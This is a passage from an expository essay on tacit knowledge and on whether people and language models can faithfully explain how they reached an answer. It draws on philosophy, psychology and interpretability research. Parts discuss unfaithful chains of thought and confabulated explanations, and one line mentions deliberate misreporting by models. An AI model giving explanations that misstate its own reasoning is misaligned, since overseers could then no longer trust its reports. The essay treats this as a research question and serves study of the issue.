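# Can a reasoning system report how it reached its answer? Tacit knowledge and the limits of post-hoc explanation

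## The question, and how an answer to it can be checked

People can often explain how they solved a problem, and the explanation may or may not match what they did. Someone can pick out a friend's face on a crowded platform at once. If asked how, she may mention his hair or the way he stands, or say that she just knew. Tacit knowledge is knowledge of this kind, which people show in what they do but cannot fully put into words. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote that "there are things that we know but cannot tell".

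The same question now arises for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. If a user asks a model how it reached an answer, it will give a fluent explanation. Psychologists have tested people's explanations of their own thinking for decades, and computer scientists have more recently run related tests on models. Both groups need other evidence of what happened to check an explanation, and that evidence is hard to get.

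### What a report can be right or wrong about

A system's report is whatever it says about how it reached an answer. Suppose a loan officer turns down an application and says that she noticed two missed payments, that they worried her more than the low income did, and that she looked at the income only afterwards. She is making claims about which factors mattered, how much each one mattered, what steps she took, and in what order. Any of these claims can be true while the rest are false. For example, she may be right that the missed payments mattered but badly wrong about how much.

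The claims also call for different evidence. To learn whether the missed payments mattered, an experimenter can give her the same file without them. To learn how much they mattered, the experimenter needs her decisions on many files in which payments and income vary separately. We can infer little about the steps or their order from the final decision, so testing a claim about them requires data recorded while she decides, such as the eye movements and intermediate moves mentioned in *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980). Evidence that people misjudge a factor's weight therefore doesn't show whether they can recount their steps.

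Reports also differ in when they are given. A concurrent report is given while the person is solving the problem, as in thinking aloud. A post-hoc explanation, also known as a retrospective report, comes after the answer. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) gives an example of thinking aloud during the mental multiplication of 24 by 36: "carry the 2," "fourteen," "one forty four," "let's see," "seven twenty." These fragments explain very little on their own, but a reader who knows long multiplication can place nearly all of them. Six times 4 is 24, so carry the 2; six times 2, plus the 2, is 14, which gives 144; thirty times 24 is 720; and the sum is 864.

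In the studies that Ericsson and Simon reviewed, people who merely voiced their thoughts had the same sequence of thoughts as people who worked in silence. People who had to describe and explain their thinking often performed differently, and mostly better, because they worked more methodically to make themselves understood. Other experimenters have found exceptions. In one set of tests, talking aloud changed people's accuracy on simple addition and on choices between gambles. Thinking aloud also leaves out much of the knowledge and processing behind a good performance.

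Another risk of post-hoc explanation is that the question may ask about something the person never attended to. They then have nothing to remember and have to infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon illustrate how hard it is to tell memory from inference. People asked whether they broke a problem into subgoals can reply "yes" without consulting any memory of solving it. If someone immediately names particular subgoals that suit the problem and fit the other evidence, the reply is much harder to explain without supposing a real memory.

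### A sound justification can be a false history

A pupil might also get 864 for 24 times 36 by a different route. She notices that 24 and 36 are six below and six above 30, so the product is 30² − 6², or 900 − 36. When her teacher asks how she got the answer, she writes out the long multiplication, 144 + 720 = 864. Every line is correct and the working proves the answer, but it is a false account of how she found it.

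Confabulation is a sincere but false account of one's own reasons, made up without realising it. The pupil is confabulating if she believes she did the long multiplication, but if she wrote it down because the teacher gives marks for it, she is following a convention or lying. It is much less clear what sincerity would be for a language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, applies the word "confabulation" to any coherent explanation that does not reflect the model's actual computation, and treats deliberate misreporting as a separate failure.

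*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The pupil's written long multiplication is highly plausible but quite unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful without justifying the answer, as when a pupil makes a slip, answers 854, and correctly describes the slip.

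Plausibility is much easier to measure than faithfulness, since a researcher only has to ask people what they think. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that such ratings are worthless as evidence of faithfulness, because a rater who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also warn against treating usefulness as evidence of faithfulness, and imagine a system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly drove its decision. It actually highlights random content words when the decision is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, but the highlights don't show how the system decides. Unfaithful explanations are most dangerous when someone acts on the explanation itself, such as a judge who reads a model's reasons for predicting that a defendant will reoffend.

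Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes, so it must leave something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore conclude that if a single counterexample were enough to reject a method, every method would be rejected. They suggest asking instead how faithful a method is for particular tasks and inputs.

### Which steps count as "the steps"

The same process can be correctly described in several ways, which complicates judging whether a report is wrong. The pupil multiplied two numbers. To do so, she recalled, by some route she could not describe, that 30 squared is 900, and then subtracted 36. At a finer level of detail, a great many nerve cells fired. She can report the subtraction and leave out the nerve cells without making a mistake, but she would be wrong to report long multiplication, because her report is about arithmetic steps and she took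 different ones.

At the coarsest level, the mistake disappears again. Long multiplication and the difference of squares give the same product for every pair of numbers, so no list of questions and answers can show which method the pupil used. This is a problem for one of the assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind existing tests of faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. A test based on this assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg described but did not endorse, cannot detect the pupil's mistake.

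Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, make a similar point about written steps, using the Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in counting problems and begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The rule computes each number from all the earlier ones:

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\, C_{n-1-i}, \qquad C_0 = 1.$$

A program that works out 42 this way writes down 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 as it goes, and it needs every one of them. That list doesn't explain how the program got 42, because it contains the results of the steps but not the rule. A different program could compute two numbers at a time and write down only the second. Another could add ten to everything it writes, producing 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtract the ten each time it reads a number back. It would still reach 42, but a reader who took the written numbers at face value would misread every one.

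So a fair test must first specify the level of description. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares how its model Claude adds 36 and 59 with how Claude describes doing it, at the level of arithmetic steps. Some processes may have no description in ordinary words at the level that matters. Barez and colleagues note recent doubts about whether everything meaningful inside a model corresponds to a human concept. When two computations run in parallel, the question of which came first may also have no answer.

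### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the text so far into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In the standard design, each layer moves information between positions in the text, which is called attention, and transforms the numbers at each position separately. It adds its results to a running total, which it passes to the next layer. The numbers the model computes along the way are called activations. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one of these tokens. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it yields one token.

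To write a sentence, the software appends the new token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Levy and colleagues write this as

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k),$$

where $S_k$ is the text after $k$ passes, $M$ is the model and $\oplus$ means "append". Nothing else carries over from one pass to the next. In practice the software keeps some earlier intermediate results to save time, but this store holds only what the model would recompute, identically, from the text.

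A model's layers limit how much computation it can do in a single pass. A model can get around this limit by writing intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its final answer, because each pass can then build on what earlier passes wrote. A reasoning model is trained to write such text without being prompted to. Levy and colleagues compare this process to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word each time. The person would write down whatever helped with the next ten seconds. They would leave much of their thinking off the board, and some of their notes might be in a private shorthand.

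A chain of thought is therefore produced during the reasoning, like a concurrent report, but the answer may depend on it in a way that it does not depend on thinking aloud. When training rewards only the final answer, as it often does, nothing directly pushes the text to describe anything accurately. Levy and colleagues go further and hold that the text is not a faithful explanation. Their whiteboard and Catalan number examples show only that a computation can use text to reach the right answer without the text describing that computation. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens, and Levy and colleagues themselves allow that training on so much human writing may incline models to use words in their ordinary sense.

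Suppose a user asks a model for 24 times 36, the model immediately writes "864", and the user asks, "How did you get that?" The model generates its post-hoc explanation with new forward passes over text that now contains the question, the answer and the request for an explanation. It could write a good explanation from that text alone, as could a stranger who read the conversation and knew some arithmetic. The model could explain "864" just as fluently if someone else had typed it into the model's side of the conversation.

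The model's design allows it to use traces of its earlier computation when it explains how it reached 864. During the new passes, the model recreates the activations that the earlier text first produced, or the software retrieves them from storage, and attention can draw on them. Researchers disagree about whether models do use these traces. This is the question of privileged access, meaning information about a system's own states that an outsider could not get from its inputs and outputs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, states outright that language models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs. Barez and colleagues judge from the experiments so far that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

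### Ways to find out what the system did

Checking a report requires ground truth, which here means evidence about the process that does not depend on the report. Nobody can directly observe the reasoning of a person or a model. A researcher can record every activation in a model and still not know what the numbers mean. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, tests of faithfulness therefore use stand-ins for the process, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts. There are six main ways to get evidence about the process.

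- Fit a model to the decisions: collect many of them, find a formula that reproduces them, and compare the weights in the formula with the weights that the person claims to use.
- Plant a cause, such as a hint in the question, confirm that it changes the answers by running the same question without it, and see whether the report mentions it.
- Alter the written steps, by cutting the chain of thought short or putting an error into it, and see whether the answer changes.
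- Read the internals, for example with a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a piece of information from a model's activations, and see whether an intermediate result that the report mentions is there at all.
- Alter the internals, as Anthropic did when it swapped the concept of Texas for that of California while Claude was naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.
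- Test the report's predictions, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) does, by giving the report to someone else, or to another model, and measuring whether it helps them predict what the system will do with new questions.

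## Arguments that we know more than we can say

All of these methods compare a report with something the system did. Several philosophers have argued that part of a skilled performance cannot be reported, however honest and careful the speaker is. Their arguments, if sound, would prove different things.

Suppose a baker makes good bread but her apprentice's loaves keep failing. She may never have mentioned that her oven runs hot because the apprentice never asked. That knowledge is only unsaid, and she could state it if asked. She may also judge by touch when the dough is ready without knowing what she is feeling for. She can't state that knowledge, although a food scientist with the right instruments could discover and state it. The strongest claim is that some knowledge can't be stated by anyone, however much they study it and whatever instruments they use.

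The difference affects how a researcher can check a report. If the knower has merely left something unsaid, further questions can fill the gaps. If she cannot say it, her report will have gaps or inventions, but a researcher can still find out what happened and compare the report with that. If nobody could say it, the researcher would have no statement to compare the report with.

### Ryle's regress

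The philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting a truth about how to act and then acting on it. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he called this idea the "intellectualist legend". Philosophers disagree about exactly how his argument works, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out several versions. Applied to a chess player, the simplest one goes like this:

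1. Assume that she plays a move intelligently only if she first considers a rule, such as "castle early", and considers it intelligently.
2. Considering a rule is itself something she does, and she can do it well or badly. She might call to mind a rule that doesn't suit the position.
3. By the assumption, she considers "castle early" intelligently only if she first considers another rule, about which rules to think of, and considers that one intelligently too.
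4. That rule needs a further rule, and so on without end, so she never moves a piece.

People do play chess, so the assumption is false. At some point they must act intelligently without consulting anything first.

Ryle found a parallel in logic. In a dialogue from 1895, Lewis Carroll's tortoise accepts two premises, (A) that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other and (B) that two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing. He won't accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant a further premise (C), that if A and B are true then Z is true. The tortoise grants C and still won't accept Z. Achilles then needs a premise (D), that if A, B and C are true then Z is true, and so on without end. Ryle told the story with a student in place of the tortoise, and concluded that knowing a rule of inference is being able to draw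 the conclusion, not possessing "a bit of extra information". In the same way, a rule stored in a computer does nothing until some mechanism applies it.

Ryle's critics reply that people can use a fact without considering it. In Carl Ginet's 1975 example, a person leaving a room knows that the door will open if she turns the knob and pushes, and she shows that she knows it by doing so automatically, without thinking about it. If using knowledge doesn't require an earlier act of considering it, the regress never starts. Some scholars think Ryle wanted to establish only that no such act is required. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* presents him as making the much stronger claim that intelligence doesn't require grasping truths or performing any particular inner act. On that reading, a critic who replaces conscious consideration with unconscious mental representations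 assumes what Ryle disputes.

The regress can also return in a new form. A driver who remembers to check her blind spot when reversing is acting intelligently, even though she didn't set out to remember. Picking the right fact to act on can be intelligent in the same way. If every intelligent performance draws on knowing how, and knowing how is just knowing facts, then picking the right fact requires knowing another fact, which must itself be picked, and so on.

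Even if the regress argument succeeds, it doesn't show that anything is unsayable. It concerns only what has to happen before an act, so a chess player who consulted no rule may still be able to say exactly why she moved. The argument does give a reason to be careful with rules that people state afterwards. "I castled because one should castle early" may describe her habits perfectly but be wrong about how she chose this move, if no such thought came before it.

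### The reply that knowing how is knowing facts

In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived the view that Ryle attacked. On their account, knowing how to swim is knowing, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for oneself to swim.

The obvious objection is that someone can know such a fact without knowing how to swim. If an instructor points at a swimmer and correctly tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too," the beginner can believe her and still be unable to swim. Stanley and Williamson answer that the knower has to grasp the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", roughly, in a form that can guide his own movements. Several critics find this notion obscure, and one worries that it reintroduces knowing how under another name. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that it cannot solve the problem.

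Stanley later tried to do without it. He suggested that the beginner has learned only how he could swim after training, whereas knowing how to swim means knowing how one could swim in one's present physical state. But a good swimmer, Mary, might forget how she swims while her body stays the same. If she watched a film of herself swimming the day before, she would learn that this is how she can swim in her present state, but she would still drown if someone threw her into a pool.

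Stanley (2011), in *Know How*, blames much of the resistance to treating know-how as factual knowledge on a false picture of such knowledge as contemplative and cut off from action. The article *Skill* quotes his example of a baseball fielder who automatically raises his glove at the right moment. Knowing when to raise a glove still looks like knowledge of a fact, so acting automatically doesn't show that the knowledge behind the action is of another kind. Fridland, in *Problems with Intellectualism*, objects that Stanley relies on automatic mechanisms to stop Ryle's regress, and that this leaves him without an adequate account of skilled action.

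Who is right matters less for the question of reports than one might expect, because the reply to Ryle does not rule out tacit knowledge. While swimming in her better days, Mary could have said, "This is a way for me to swim." On Stanley and Williamson's account, that sentence expresses what she knew, but nobody who heard it would have learned to swim. So even if all knowing how is knowledge of facts, people may know facts that they cannot put into words that would help a listener.

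Carlotta Pavese tries to make practical modes of presentation less mysterious by comparing them to computer programs, which break a task down into the smallest operations that a system can perform. For the pupil who multiplied 24 by 36, recalling that 30 squared is 900 was one such operation, so she could not break it down any further. Pavese's comparison suggests that a report has to stop at such operations. If she is right, a report can be correct down to that level without explaining how the system performs them.

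### Polanyi's hammer, pianist and cyclist

Polanyi explained tacit knowledge in terms of attention. A man hammering a nail attends to the nail, and Polanyi called this focal awareness. The man also has what Polanyi called subsidiary awareness of the handle against his palm, because he relies on that feeling to guide the next blow without attending to it. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) explain in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* that Polanyi thought all tacit knowing had this structure. We attend *from* many particulars *to* the whole they make up, as when we attend from a nose, a mouth and a hairline to a friend's face.

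Polanyi also thought that focal and subsidiary awareness exclude each other. A pianist who starts attending to his fingers, for example, falters. If so, asking someone to report on a process can disrupt it by turning a subsidiary detail into the focus of attention. This cannot hold for all thinking, since Ericsson and Simon found that people who had to explain themselves while solving problems mostly did better. It is more plausible for fast bodily skills, but even there it shows only that the pianist cannot describe his fingering *while* playing well. He could still describe it afterwards by watching a film of his hands, as could anyone else.

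Faces are a harder case. Polanyi described the police Identikit, a stock of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines from which a witness builds up a likeness. A witness who might have said she couldn't describe a man can convey his face quite well with the kit, which suggests that much of what she knew had merely gone unsaid. But she still can't say how she tells which drawn nose matches the one she remembers.

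Polanyi's best-known example is the cyclist, in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). A cyclist who begins to fall to the right steers to the right. The bicycle then follows a curve, which pushes the rider back towards upright. Polanyi gave the rule: for a given angle of imbalance, the sharpness of the curve is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. It follows from school mechanics. For a bicycle leaning at an angle $\theta$, moving at speed $v$ along a curve of radius $r$, the tipping effect of gravity $g$ and the righting effect of the curve balance when

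$$g\sin\theta = \frac{v^2}{r}\cos\theta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{r} = \frac{g\tan\theta}{v^2}.$$

At a lean of 5 degrees, the curve must have a radius of about 29 metres at 5 metres per second and about 7 metres at half that speed.

Hardly any cyclist knows this rule. One who learned it could not ride by it, because he would have to measure his lean and speed and redo the division at every wobble. Polanyi added that the rule leaves out other factors that matter on a real bicycle, so a rider who managed to follow it would still fall off.

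The cyclist example shows that a person can know something he cannot put into words himself. It does not prove that some knowledge is beyond words altogether, as people often claim, because Polanyi could state the rule that most cyclists cannot, and a physicist can say at least approximately what the cyclist knows. The example also shows, as Ryle argued, that stating a rule is different from being able to use it.

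A person can describe a skilled action accurately and still misreport how they produced it. Suppose that a cyclist with a physics degree says, "I steered in proportion to my lean, divided by the square of my speed." The formula may fit his path very well even if his nervous system did something simpler, such as turning towards the fall until he stopped falling.

### Collins and Dreyfus

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, ranging from the unsaid to the unsayable. He called knowledge relational when it goes unsaid only because of how people relate to one another. For example, the baker may not have mentioned her hot oven because nobody asked, because she assumed everyone knew, or because she wanted to keep it secret.

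Somatic tacit knowledge depends on what human bodies and brains are like. The standard example is balancing on a bicycle. Collins held that the physics of riding is fully explicable in principle, but that people cannot calculate fast enough to use it. So others can state this knowledge even though the rider cannot. According to Chuma and colleagues, though, Collins counted somatic knowledge as explicable in the sense that a machine can reproduce it. This is a weaker requirement than stating the knowledge in words, since an engineer could train a robot to ride without learning much about how it does so.

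Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society. A cyclist in traffic needs to know not only how to balance but also when drivers in that city will give way and what a glance or a raised hand means there. These conventions change, and people learn them by living among others who know them. Of Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge, this comes closest to being impossible for anyone to put into words. He did not expect anyone to make it explicit in the foreseeable future, but he offers no proof that it could never be done.

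In 2026 Collins and Thorne applied the idea to language models. They argue that the models cannot currently access what scientists learn in conversation within small expert groups, which helps scientists decide which papers to take seriously. If the obstacle is that these conversations are missing from the training text, recording them would remove at least some of it. In that case the knowledge can be put into words but has not been written down.

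In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI built on hand-written rules would fail because skilled performance depends on having a body and being in a situation, which rules cannot capture. Ryle's regress makes this claim more plausible. Applying a rule such as "brake when a child is near the road" takes judgement about what counts as near, and applying a further rule for "near" would take judgement too.

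Programmers did later build many systems out of rules that experts had stated, and the mixed record of these expert systems fits Dreyfus's prediction, but it fits a weaker explanation equally well. If experts cannot state their own rules, programs built from what they say will be poor even if better rules exist for someone else to find. Language models are evidence both for and against Dreyfus's view. They learned from examples to do things for which nobody had managed to write the rules, as he might have expected, but they learned to write and translate without a body.

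### Tacit knowledge as hidden structure

Another group of philosophers used "tacit knowledge" to mean a structure inside a person or machine that produces behaviour, whether or not that person or machine can access it. Noam Chomsky had proposed in 1965 that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language. Most English speakers can tell that "the dog which I saw it" is wrong without being able to state the rule it breaks.

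Jerry Fodor defended this kind of explanation in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (1968). He imagined a little man in the head who ties our shoes by fetching a manual and carrying out its instructions. The little man was a joke, but Fodor was serious about the form of the explanation. He argued that if someone can tie her shoes but not explain how, and the best simulation of her behaviour works through a certain sequence of operations, then she tacitly knows that sequence. This avoids Ryle's regress because the complicated instructions break down into elementary operations that the nervous system performs without instructions.

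W. V. Quine objected in 1970 that many sets of rules would fit the same behaviour. If the speaker has none of them in mind, what makes one set the rules she really follows? The pupil's two ways of multiplying raise the same difficulty.

Martin Davies proposed an account of tacit knowledge in 1990. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains it with a small network that completes sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin". On this account, the network tacitly knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris only if it meets three conditions.

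- *Semantic description.* Its inputs and outputs stand for something, as "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris" do.
- *Causal systematicity.* A single component does the work whenever the network gets from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower to "Paris". Davies called such a component a "causal common factor". A network that had memorised each sentence separately would have none.
- *Syntactic structure.* All the sentences about the Eiffel Tower share some physical property inside the network, and that property is what sends them to the common component.

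A researcher can test Quine's claim by altering the common component, which should change all the answers about the Eiffel Tower together. In the network that had memorised its sentences, altering one connection would change only one answer.

Davies himself denied that standard neural networks could pass the test. They represent a word as a pattern of activity spread over many units, and the pattern varies with context, so the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee". If a word's patterns have no property in common, nothing guarantees that the same component will process all of them.

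Budding argues that Davies's requirement is too strict. A language model represents words with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. She proposes that this similarity is enough, since it lets the model recognise related inputs and handle them in the same way. Her evidence that models do so comes from experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) on GPT-J, an early language model. Meng's team corrupted the model's activations so that it no longer gave the Eiffel Tower's location correctly, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought back the right answer. The ones that did were in particular middle layers. The team then edited the weights there so that the model placed the tower in another city. The change carried over to paraphrases and related questions. For example, a model edited to place the tower in Berlin would mention passing the Brandenburg Gate on the walk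 there. Most unrelated facts stayed the same.

That is roughly what Davies's test requires. Some edits failed to spread, however, and some damaged other facts. More seriously, Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) found that edits in other layers worked about as well. If researchers can make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin by editing a layer that the first step did not pick out, a successful edit is weak evidence that the fact was stored there before the edit. The edit may have built a new route to "Berlin" instead of changing the old route to "Paris". Budding mentions the finding and calls the evidence preliminary. Her argument also depends more on this evidence than Davies's does, because similar inputs need not go through the same component, whereas his shared property was supposed to ensure that they do.

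Even if Budding's argument succeeds completely, it doesn't settle whether a model can report how it reached its answer. A model asked where the Eiffel Tower is answers "Paris", so it can state this "tacit" knowledge. But it may be unable to say which component supplied the answer. Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge neither require the model to have that information nor rule it out.

### Is tacit knowledge impossible to write down?

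Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that some skills cannot be written down even in principle. This is a stronger claim than the usual one, that there would be too much to write. His example is Cook Ding, the butcher in the ancient Chinese book *Zhuangzi*, whose knife never seems to meet resistance. The best angle of Ding's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he used, which depends on the earlier angle of his wrist. These interdependent quantities vary continuously, while language and rules come in separate pieces, so Cheng concludes that language and rules cannot capture the skill.

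The trouble is that people write down mutual dependence all the time. Suppose, in a toy version of the butcher's problem, that the best wrist angle $w$ in degrees and the best force $f$ in newtons depend on each other like this:

$$w = 20 + 2f, \qquad f = 2 + \frac{w}{10}.$$

Neither $w$ nor $f$ can be settled without the other, but two short equations state the whole relationship, and their solution is $w = 30$ and $f = 5$. When the quantities also change over time, engineers use differential equations. Cheng counts mathematical formulas among the "discrete" tools. A formula is a string of separate symbols, but the symbols can refer to quantities that vary continuously, as $\theta$ and $v$ do in the cyclist's rule. His argument works against lists of if-then rules with fixed categories, which are only one way of writing something down.

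Cheng also makes two concessions that are hard to reconcile with his conclusion. He allows that a thick enough manual could in theory describe any phenomenon, and he compares description to copying a painting in mosaic, where smaller tiles give a closer copy. If more rules always bring the description closer, the obstacle is the number of rules, which is the explanation he set out to replace. A butcher's hand also has limited precision, so at some point the description would be as exact as the skill.

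Language models are also an awkward example for him. They run on digital computers, which store every weight to a limited number of digits and process it by exact rules. A patient clerk could in principle follow those rules with pencil and paper. Nobody has a version that a person could read and understand, but that limit is one of length and human comprehension.

Cheng's other main argument is a proof by contradiction. If human-readable rules could completely describe a language model, those rules would amount to an expert system. But expert systems are weaker than language models, so no such set of rules exists. The expert systems people have built were indeed weaker, but that doesn't prove that every possible set of rules would be. Nor would the proof show that the valuable abilities are exactly the unexplainable ones, as Cheng claims in the title; long multiplication, for example, is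 a valuable ability that schoolchildren can explain.

He adds that a model could not explain itself, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a sufficiently complex formal system from fully describing itself. But the theorem is about what a system can prove. If a consistent formal system of a certain kind is strong enough for arithmetic, there are some statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Gödel's proof depends on such a system being able to express claims about its own proofs. Programmers also write short programs that print their own complete source code. The theorem therefore doesn't give us a reason to doubt that a language model can describe its own workings, though there may be other good reasons.

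These objections don't rule out the more modest, ordinary view that there is too much to say. Cheng cites a mathematical result that any explanation much simpler than the model it explains must be wrong for some inputs, which supports this view. But the result applies to explanations of everything a system would do, and a report on how a system reached one answer has much less to cover. Even if nobody ever writes down all of Cook Ding's skill, he might still be able to say why he turned the blade at one particular joint.

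## Why a system may lack access to its own steps

Whether Cook Ding could explain why he turned the blade depends on what he retained of that choice when asked. Practice may have removed the steps he once went through. A system that still goes through steps may have learned to explain its answers without consulting them, or may have too little room to report them all. Each of these causes would produce a different kind of faulty report.

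### Practice can remove the steps

Someone dialling a friend's new telephone number has to keep it in mind and work through it digit by digit. After months of calls, she may dial it without thinking of the number. Anderson (1982) explained such changes in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* with ACT, a computer model of the mind. ACT holds facts, such as "Mary's number is 432-2815", and rules that link situations to actions. A rule applies only when its conditions match the contents of working memory, the small store of information in current use.

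At first the caller has the fact and two general rules, which work for any number:

- If the goal is to dial a number, dial its first digit.
- If you have just dialled one digit, dial the one after it.

With practice, ACT merges rules that follow one another into a single rule, such as "dial the first digit and then the second", a process Anderson called composition. ACT also writes the digits themselves into the rule, which becomes "if the goal is to dial Mary's number, dial 4 and then 3". He called this proceduralization. Repeating both processes produces the rule "if the goal is to dial Mary's number, dial 432-2815", and ACT no longer has to fetch the number or hold it in working memory.

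If people can report only what passes through working memory, the practised caller has much less to report. She may still know the number, because, as Anderson noted, forming the new rule doesn't erase it from memory. He thought that people who can recover a number only by dialling it have probably stopped using the remembered number and forgotten it. An expert who remembers her original instructions can therefore recite them as her method when she actually used a compiled rule. Her account may sometimes be true, because the old rules survive alongside the new ones. In Anderson's account of a simple recognition task, both routes run at once and the faster one determines the response.

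Some of Anderson's evidence came from a student learning the side-angle-side postulate, which says that two triangles are congruent if two sides and the angle between them match. On the first problem that needed it, the student repeated the postulate's wording, matched the sides and the angle one at a time, and lost his place. On the fourth, he named the postulate almost at once. Anderson inferred that the student now matched the postulate in a single step. But the student also said that he was taking a guess and that "There is only one of two". The exercises followed a section that taught two such postulates, so he may have chosen by elimination. His silence about the steps is also weak evidence, because people thinking aloud leave out much of what they do.

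Practice can also affect a person's choice without giving them a reason they could report. In experiments from the 1940s that Anderson discusses, students solved a series of geometry problems by proving triangles congruent. They then used the same method on a problem with a much simpler proof, which students without that practice were more likely to find. ACT reproduces this effect because recent use strengthens its rules. If asked why she chose congruent triangles, a student could correctly reply that they prove the result, but her answer would leave out the practice that made her choose them.

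Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes a similar mechanism in Soar, a system for building AI agents with a structure inspired by the human mind. When an agent's rules don't settle what to do next, Soar opens a separate workspace, called a substate, and works through the problem there. When the substate produces a result, Soar traces which facts about the original situation the result depended on. It then builds a new rule, called a chunk, with those facts as its conditions and the result as its action. The next time the situation arises, the chunk gives the result directly.

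*Procedural Knowledge Learning*, part of the Soar manual, describes an agent that does subtraction. To subtract 137 from 500, the agent can't take 7 from 0, and the next digit is also 0, so it borrows from the 5. The 5 becomes 4, and the middle 0 becomes 10. The middle digit then lends to the last 0, leaving 9 in the middle and 10 at the end, and 10 − 7 is 3. An older version of Soar would learn a rule, called a chunk, for exactly this pattern: if 0 is above 7, and the 0 and 5 to its left have become 9 and 4, write 3. The agent learned 1,263 such rules. A newer version replaces the particular digits with general conditions, such as "the top digit is smaller than the bottom one", and the same agent needs only 8 rules.

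Soar can lose the intermediate steps even on the first attempt. When a substate is finished, Soar deletes everything in it except the results, and its memory of past events stores snapshots of only the main workspace. If someone later asked the agent how it got the 3, it could recall the problem and the digits it had written in that workspace, but not the reasoning that connected them.

A programmer can still see that reasoning with Soar's debugging command *explain*, which displays the rules that fired on the way to a chunk if the programmer has asked Soar to record them. By default, Soar doesn't record them all. So chunking itself doesn't force the agent to lose its history, and someone could design an agent to keep and consult such records.

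If practice hides the steps, beginners should describe their steps more accurately than experts do, and experts should be able to report their steps again when an unfamiliar problem slows them down. Experts' false reports should resemble the instructions they learned from. Someone who learned without instructions, as many cyclists did, would have none to repeat.

### Learning to do and learning to explain

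Anderson's student began with a stated rule and built his skill from it. A language model can acquire the skill and the explanation separately. Its main training adjusts its weights to predict the next token in a large collection of mostly human writing. When the text contains "24 × 36 = 864", training favours any internal method that makes "864" more likely. The model also learns how people write out long multiplication, because some of the text contains worked solutions and it has to predict steps such as "carry the 2". This training doesn't compare the worked solutions with the model's own method for reaching 864.

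If the two remain unconnected, a model asked how it got 864 will write what a person would probably have written. Claude may be doing this when it describes adding 36 and 59 in a way that doesn't match how it adds them.

Explanations learned this way should still be right when the model uses the same method as people. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that it identified the state as Texas and then the capital as Austin, all within a single forward pass. A person would explain the answer the same way, so a model could give a true explanation just by imitating people. That explanation would be incomplete, though, because the researchers also found a shortcut operating alongside the two steps.

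A model's explanation should also match its method when the model writes out its steps before answering and actually uses them, or when training rewards explanations for accurately describing what the model does. The two should differ most where the easiest method for a network is unlike the easiest one for a person. Arithmetic is a plausible example, because a person with a pencil works on one column at a time, while a network layer can do many calculations at once.

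Even if a model learns to answer and to explain separately, the two abilities may share internal steps. The activations that represent Texas while the model finds the answer could also help it write "Texas" in the explanation. Correct explanations of familiar methods can't show whether this happens, because the model could also produce them by imitation. A model that uses a method people rarely describe provides a better test. If its explanation names that method, it is much less likely to be imitating.

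### How much a report can hold

A model that could consult its steps would still be unable to report everything it computes. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, studied OLMo 3 32B, a model whose weights are public at every stage of training. It has 64 layers, and each passes on a list of 5,120 numbers for every token, so the lists for one token contain

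$$64 \times 5{,}120 = 327{,}680$$

values. That leaves out the numbers computed inside each layer. At 16 bits per value, the precision that Rubin and colleagues used, the lists take up about 5.2 million bits.

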